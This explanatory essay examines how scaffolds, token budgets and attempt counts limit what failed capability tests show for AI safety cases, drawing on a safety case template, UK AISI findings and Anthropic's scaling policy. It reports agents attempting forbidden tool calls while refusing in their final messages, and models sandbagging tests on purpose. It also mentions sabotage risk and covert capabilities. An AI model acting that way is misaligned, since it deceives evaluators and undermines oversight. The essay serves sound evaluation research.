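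An evaluator who reads only an agent's final message can miss harmful actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models with tools in 17,420 runs, many of which used manipulative requests. Every model sometimes refused in its final message after it had already attempted a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Even so, the system prompt's wording changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

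Scaffolds can also make agents safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested one that adds an explicit safety check and makes refusal one of the actions an agent can choose. In its tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks without these additions and refused more than 90% with them, while still completing 93% and 99% of harmless tasks, respectively. Part of the gain may come from giving the agent a way to refuse. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model with no refusal option typed its refusals into the tool for submitting answers.

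## What can a test with one scaffold say about whether a model is safe to deploy?

Refusals can disappear when the scaffold changes, so a developer may prefer to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm even if it never refuses. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument and observe that developers largely relied on it at the time, sometimes without stating it. The evidence for inability is that the model failed tests, and those failures depend on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model.

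### What a failure leaves open

A genuine success proves a capability whatever the scaffold, but after a failure the evaluator knows only that this scaffold, with this budget, did not produce one. Let X₀ and b₀ be the scaffold and budget in the test, and let A be all the combinations of scaffold and budget that someone could realistically use, including the tested one. Then

```
highest S(M, X, b, T) over all (X, b) in A  ≥  S(M, X₀, b₀, T)
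```

The test measures the right-hand side, but a claim of inability is about the left-hand side. To get from one to the other, the developer needs a further premise, that nobody could raise the score by more than some margin m. If D is the score at which the model would count as dangerous, the argument works only when

S(M, X₀, b₀, T) + m < D

A low token budget alone can cause a test to miss a capability. In UK AISI's longer simulated cyberattack, success took at least 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded failure for every model, including any that could succeed with a larger budget.

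The number of attempts matters in the same way. Unless it states otherwise, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results from ten attempts per task. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a three in four chance of failing all ten attempts, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Whether an attacker could make 100 attempts depends on the target. An attacker can search a copy of some software for flaws without being noticed, but repeated attacks on a live server may alert its owner.

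### The hidden premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft makers already use them. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the ability. They start from that broad claim and replace it step by step with narrower ones, until a test can support each:

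| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The AI cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical national infrastructure | Expert advice on which scenarios matter |
| Proxy tasks | Staying below apprentice level on two sets of hacking exercises implies that the scenario is of no concern | Experiments with people of known skill, expert judgement |
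| Result | The AI stayed below that level in a particular test | Scores, independent review |
| Elicitation | The test did not underestimate the AI | Records of the tuning, transcripts, fine-tuning results |

The last row contains the premise about the best scaffold. Without it, the low score in the row above has no bearing on what an attacker could do. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two reasons a test might underestimate a model's capability. In ordinary underelicitation, the evaluators did not try hard enough. In sandbagging, the model underperforms on purpose, and a better scaffold might not reveal this. By December 2025, UK AISI had seen models sandbag when prompted to, but not spontaneously.

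How much effort evaluators must put into elicitation depends on the attacker in the risk model. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, Goemans and colleagues recommend a full tuning process like METR's, which ideally ends only when the evaluators know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. That standard covers only techniques known at the time of the test, so the premise can later become false even if nobody made a mistake.

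The template also tests the model as an agent, even though the risk model is about helping a person. Goemans and colleagues reason that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model, and that this agent might be more capable than the attacker using a chat window. A study of volunteers chatting with the model would miss that possibility.

They also list objections that could defeat the elicitation claim. Evaluators can watch public leaderboards for better scaffolds, but some people have reasons to keep theirs secret. A state may have private data, such as an unpublished collection of software vulnerabilities, that would make fine-tuning more effective than anything the evaluators could try. In both cases, they propose setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that the model could improve somewhat after the test and still be below the truly dangerous level.

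The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. If an argument needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the claim about elicitation is only 70% likely and the other four stay at 95%, the chance drops to about 57%. The model may be harmless even if a claim is false, so these figures measure how strongly the argument supports its conclusion, not the probability of an attack.

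By the end of 2025, it had become hard to make an inability argument for leading models with the danger line set at apprentice level. UK AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, it tested the first model that could complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. These scores are for models working alone, so they do not directly measure how much a model helps a beginner. But a developer who claimed that such a model could not raise a beginner to apprentice level would need strong evidence that the score overstates the help.

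### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 38% in the test. Tuning the scaffold has raised the scores of comparable systems by up to 15 points. The high estimate is therefore 53%, above the 50% threshold, so the developer cannot rule out the dangerous capability.

The model may still be harmless, since its true maximum could be 40%. But the developer has no sound inability argument and needs another reason to think release is safe. With a 15-point margin, a sound inability argument would have required a score below 35%.

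If the test had 100 tasks, the 38% also has a standard error of 4.9 points. We can then be 95% confident that the model's true score in this scaffold is no higher than 46%, and adding the margin raises the estimate to 61%. Adding both allowances is cautious, because it assumes both that the test score came out too low by chance and that the gain afterwards is unusually large. With both allowances, the model could solve at most 27 of the 100 tasks and still stay below the line.

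Further elicitation can still support the safety argument if it has little effect on the score. Suppose the evaluators spend a month on tuning and the score levels off at 40%. They have now done much of the work that produced the earlier 15-point gains, so a smaller margin, perhaps 5 points, may be reasonable. That gives an estimate of 45%. If the month of tuning raises the score to 47% instead, the same margin gives an estimate of 52%. More tuning therefore reduces the margin a developer needs, but it may also show that the model is more capable than it seemed.

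The calculation depends on how gains carry over from one system to another. Suppose the 15-point gain was a rise from 20% to 35%:

| Assumption about the new model | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It gains the same number of points | 38 + 15 | 53.0% |
| Tuning removes the same share of its failures | 38 + (15/80) × 62 | 49.6% |
| Tuning multiplies its odds of success by the same factor | odds of 0.61 × 2.15 = 1.32 | 56.9% |

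Depending on the assumption used, the same evidence puts the model just below the threshold or well above it, and the test doesn't show which assumption is right. A developer who chooses after seeing the score can pick the assumption that permits release, so the developer has to settle the method beforehand.

### How large should the margin be?

A new model's gain can exceed the largest gain seen so far. If a developer has measured the gains of n earlier models and the new model is comparable to them, the chance that its gain will exceed all of theirs is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 20% with four earlier models and 5% with 19.

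New models may also differ from earlier ones in ways that affect how much a scaffold improves their scores. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining its private reasoning and summarising old context. Tuning records from models that produced no private reasoning would have been of little use in predicting this gain.

Public comparisons give only a rough idea of the margin's size. UK AISI compared a simple ReAct agent with the best outside scaffolds on SWE-bench. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Even the newest model did worse in the simple agent than the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

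The gap has since narrowed. UK AISI cannot tell whether this is because scaffolds now matter less, because the benchmark has too few hard tasks left, or because scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models. If the last explanation is right, a small gap soon after a model's release is a poor reason to choose a small safety margin.

METR found little difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial products, and expected the same for other recent models. This is some reason not to add a large margin just because a test used a general-purpose scaffold instead of a product. The finding does not show how much a new kind of scaffold could add. METR's *Resources*, its collection of early guidance for testers, describes estimates of future gains as "very approximate".

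Generous margins can hold back harmless models. Suppose ten models each score 38%, and further tuning would add 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 15 points. Only the last would cross the 50% threshold. Adding a 15-point margin to each score would hold back all ten models, while adding the median gain of 5.5 points would let all ten through, including the one that could cross the threshold.

Which error is worse depends on what it costs. If one model in ten is dangerous and the developer cannot tell which, stopping all ten is worthwhile when

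0.1 × harm from releasing a dangerous model > 0.9 × loss from stopping a harmless one

or when the harm is more than nine times the loss. For a model that might help with an attack on a power grid, the harm could easily be that large. For one that might write slightly better spam, it probably isn't.

The objection is strongest if nobody may use a model that crosses the line, but a developer can also run a longer test, release the model to a few customers first, or add safeguards. Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability from two other arguments: control, that the system cannot cause the harm with its safeguards in place, and trustworthiness, that it would behave well even though it could cause harm. With a generous margin, then, a developer often has to make one of these other arguments rather than stop the release. Trustworthiness needs its own tests in several scaffolds, because Gringras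 found that safety scores also change with the scaffold.

### Who could build the better scaffold?

The margin has to cover the people who might improve the system, and they differ in what they can change and for how long:

| Who | Access | Time available | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Prompts, their own scaffolds and sometimes a fine-tuning service | As long as the developer offers the model | The developer, by blocking accounts or withdrawing the model |
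| The developer | The weights, all internal tools and further training | As long as it keeps the model | Its own management, or a regulator with the power to do so |
| Holders of open weights | The weights, any scaffold and any further training they can afford | Unlimited | Nobody, in practice |
| Thieves of weights | The same, but perhaps without the developer's software | Unlimited | Nobody, in practice, once they have a copy |

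Attackers differ in their access to the model and also, as UK AISI notes, in skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A large number of ordinary users may try more ideas than a small group that has stolen the weights, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model without the limits of a public service. METR thinks people with that access would likely achieve significantly larger gains than those in its 2024 experiment.

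A developer might therefore need a small margin for users of its website and a much larger one for thieves. If its security makes theft very unlikely, it can reasonably give the larger estimate less weight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, recommends that all developers in the industry make a "strong argument" that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm from chemical and biological weapons significantly more likely. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers also account for malicious employees and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

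Open release differs from the other cases because a developer cannot correct a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better scaffolds add one point a month to the model that scored 38%. It reaches 44% after six months and the 50% line after a year. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can repeat the test every six months and add safeguards or withdraw the model in time. If it published the weights, people can combine their copies with any scaffold invented later. The margin below the line therefore has to cover scaffold improvements for as long as the capability would be dangerous, rather than only until the next test.

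Goemans and colleagues make the same point about safety cases. Part of their template relies on watching for new kinds of attack and taking the model offline if one appears. That does not work for an open model, because people can copy and redistribute it, so its developer needs more foresight before release. They warn that even with a hosted model, harm could occur before the developer responds, and that the developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut the model down.

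Withdrawing a hosted model may keep its abilities out of reach for only a limited time. UK AISI, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones at the end of 2025. If that gap applied to hacking, people could get a similar ability from an open model within months of its first appearance in a closed one. Defenders could still use those months to repair vulnerable software.

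### A fixed model in a changing system

Developers also change the scaffold itself after release, often without announcing a new model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such updates in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding tool from Alibaba, with the same copy of a Qwen model on their own server. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

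The model solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, depending on the release, and 30.5% on average. Later releases were not reliably better. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.21, which could be due to chance, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

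Some of the 16-point range is noise. The two runs of a task gave different outcomes 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's score. The best and worst of 35 identical releases would therefore typically differ by about 10 points. The observed range is larger than chance would usually produce, so at least some updates probably changed the system's ability, but the size of the effect can't be estimated precisely from this study. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the two sets of runs agree too closely for randomness to be the explanation. That is true of the overall pattern, but randomness could still explain the score of a single release.

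The newer releases might also have scored higher with a time limit longer than ten minutes. They needed 18% more calls to the model, so the limit could have cut off more of their runs.

Two updates show how suddenly a system can change. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, released a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the score stayed at 26%. The newer version included rewritten search tools and presented tool output to the model differently. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use more than doubled and the score rose from 26% to 33%, a difference of about two standard errors. All the changes had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the software ran correctly but not how well the agent worked.

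These were tests of ordinary programming, and nobody measured whether the updates made the model more dangerous. But they show that a safety result should be reported with the scaffold version as well as the model name. If a developer tests one release and automatic updates then install another, customers are using a system that nobody has tested. A seven-point rise like the one from 26% to 33% would use up nearly half of the 15-point margin in the worked example.

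Testing every update for dangerous capabilities would be expensive. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, about 40 of them stable versions and the rest previews. It would be cheaper to run a small set of tasks on each stable version and repeat the full safety test when the score or token use jumps. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that changes to context management and to the software that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results, while changes to security features were mostly neutral. With only 35 releases, this is weak evidence about cause, but it suggests which updates to examine more closely.

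### How Anthropic's rules have handled the margin

Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly since 2023, and the changes show how hard it is to turn a safety margin into a rule. The first version included a "6x scaling buffer", a margin expressed as growth in the scale of training. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy reproduces an October 2024 review, which found that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer and that the company could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The review also found that some tests lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

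A sixfold buffer would have been small in any case. UK AISI cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute. If the two figures are comparable, better elicitation alone could have used up the whole buffer, leaving none for further training.

Later versions replaced the number with words:

| Period | Margin | Timing |
|---|---|---|
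| Before October 2024 | A sixfold scaling buffer | Tests every three months |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Capabilities "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds | Tests every six months |
| Version 3.4, from July 2026 | A "strong argument" for safety, with no fixed number | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra updates for some new models |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or with stronger safeguards if it had crossed one. Anthropic had lengthened the interval between tests partly to avoid rushing elicitation, after one round in 2024 finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods.

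The main text of version 3.4 does not specify an elicitation method or a numerical margin. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning.

There is a good argument for this flexibility, since the worked example produced three different answers from one piece of evidence, and a precise number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for overall risk for the same reason. But outsiders can check a score against a numerical rule more easily than they can check whether a margin was "sufficient", especially when the company that wants to release the model makes that judgement. In 2024, Anthropic itself expected that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

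One threshold in version 3.4 does include a budget. A model counts as able to automate AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. A scaffold that cut a model's cost from 50 times theirs to five times could therefore move it across the threshold without improving its best work.

Anthropic's rules on extra updates depend mainly on the model. The company publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A better scaffold for an old model is not a named trigger, although the next regular Risk Report could cover its effects. If a product changed as quickly as Qwen Code, about 20 to 40 stable versions would appear between one Risk Report and the next. Adding a trigger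 for large scaffold changes would close this gap.

Anthropic has also found it harder to argue that its models lack a capability. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

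Anthropic still relies partly on claims of inability. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misaligned models begins its argument with the claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The section's first limitation is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. The argument also relies on claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent the harm.

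GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, describes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they largely rely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 of the policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. Reviewers with access to the full report could check the elicitation premise directly by asking which scaffolds the testers tried, how many runs exhausted their budget, and whether the score was still rising when the tuning stopped.
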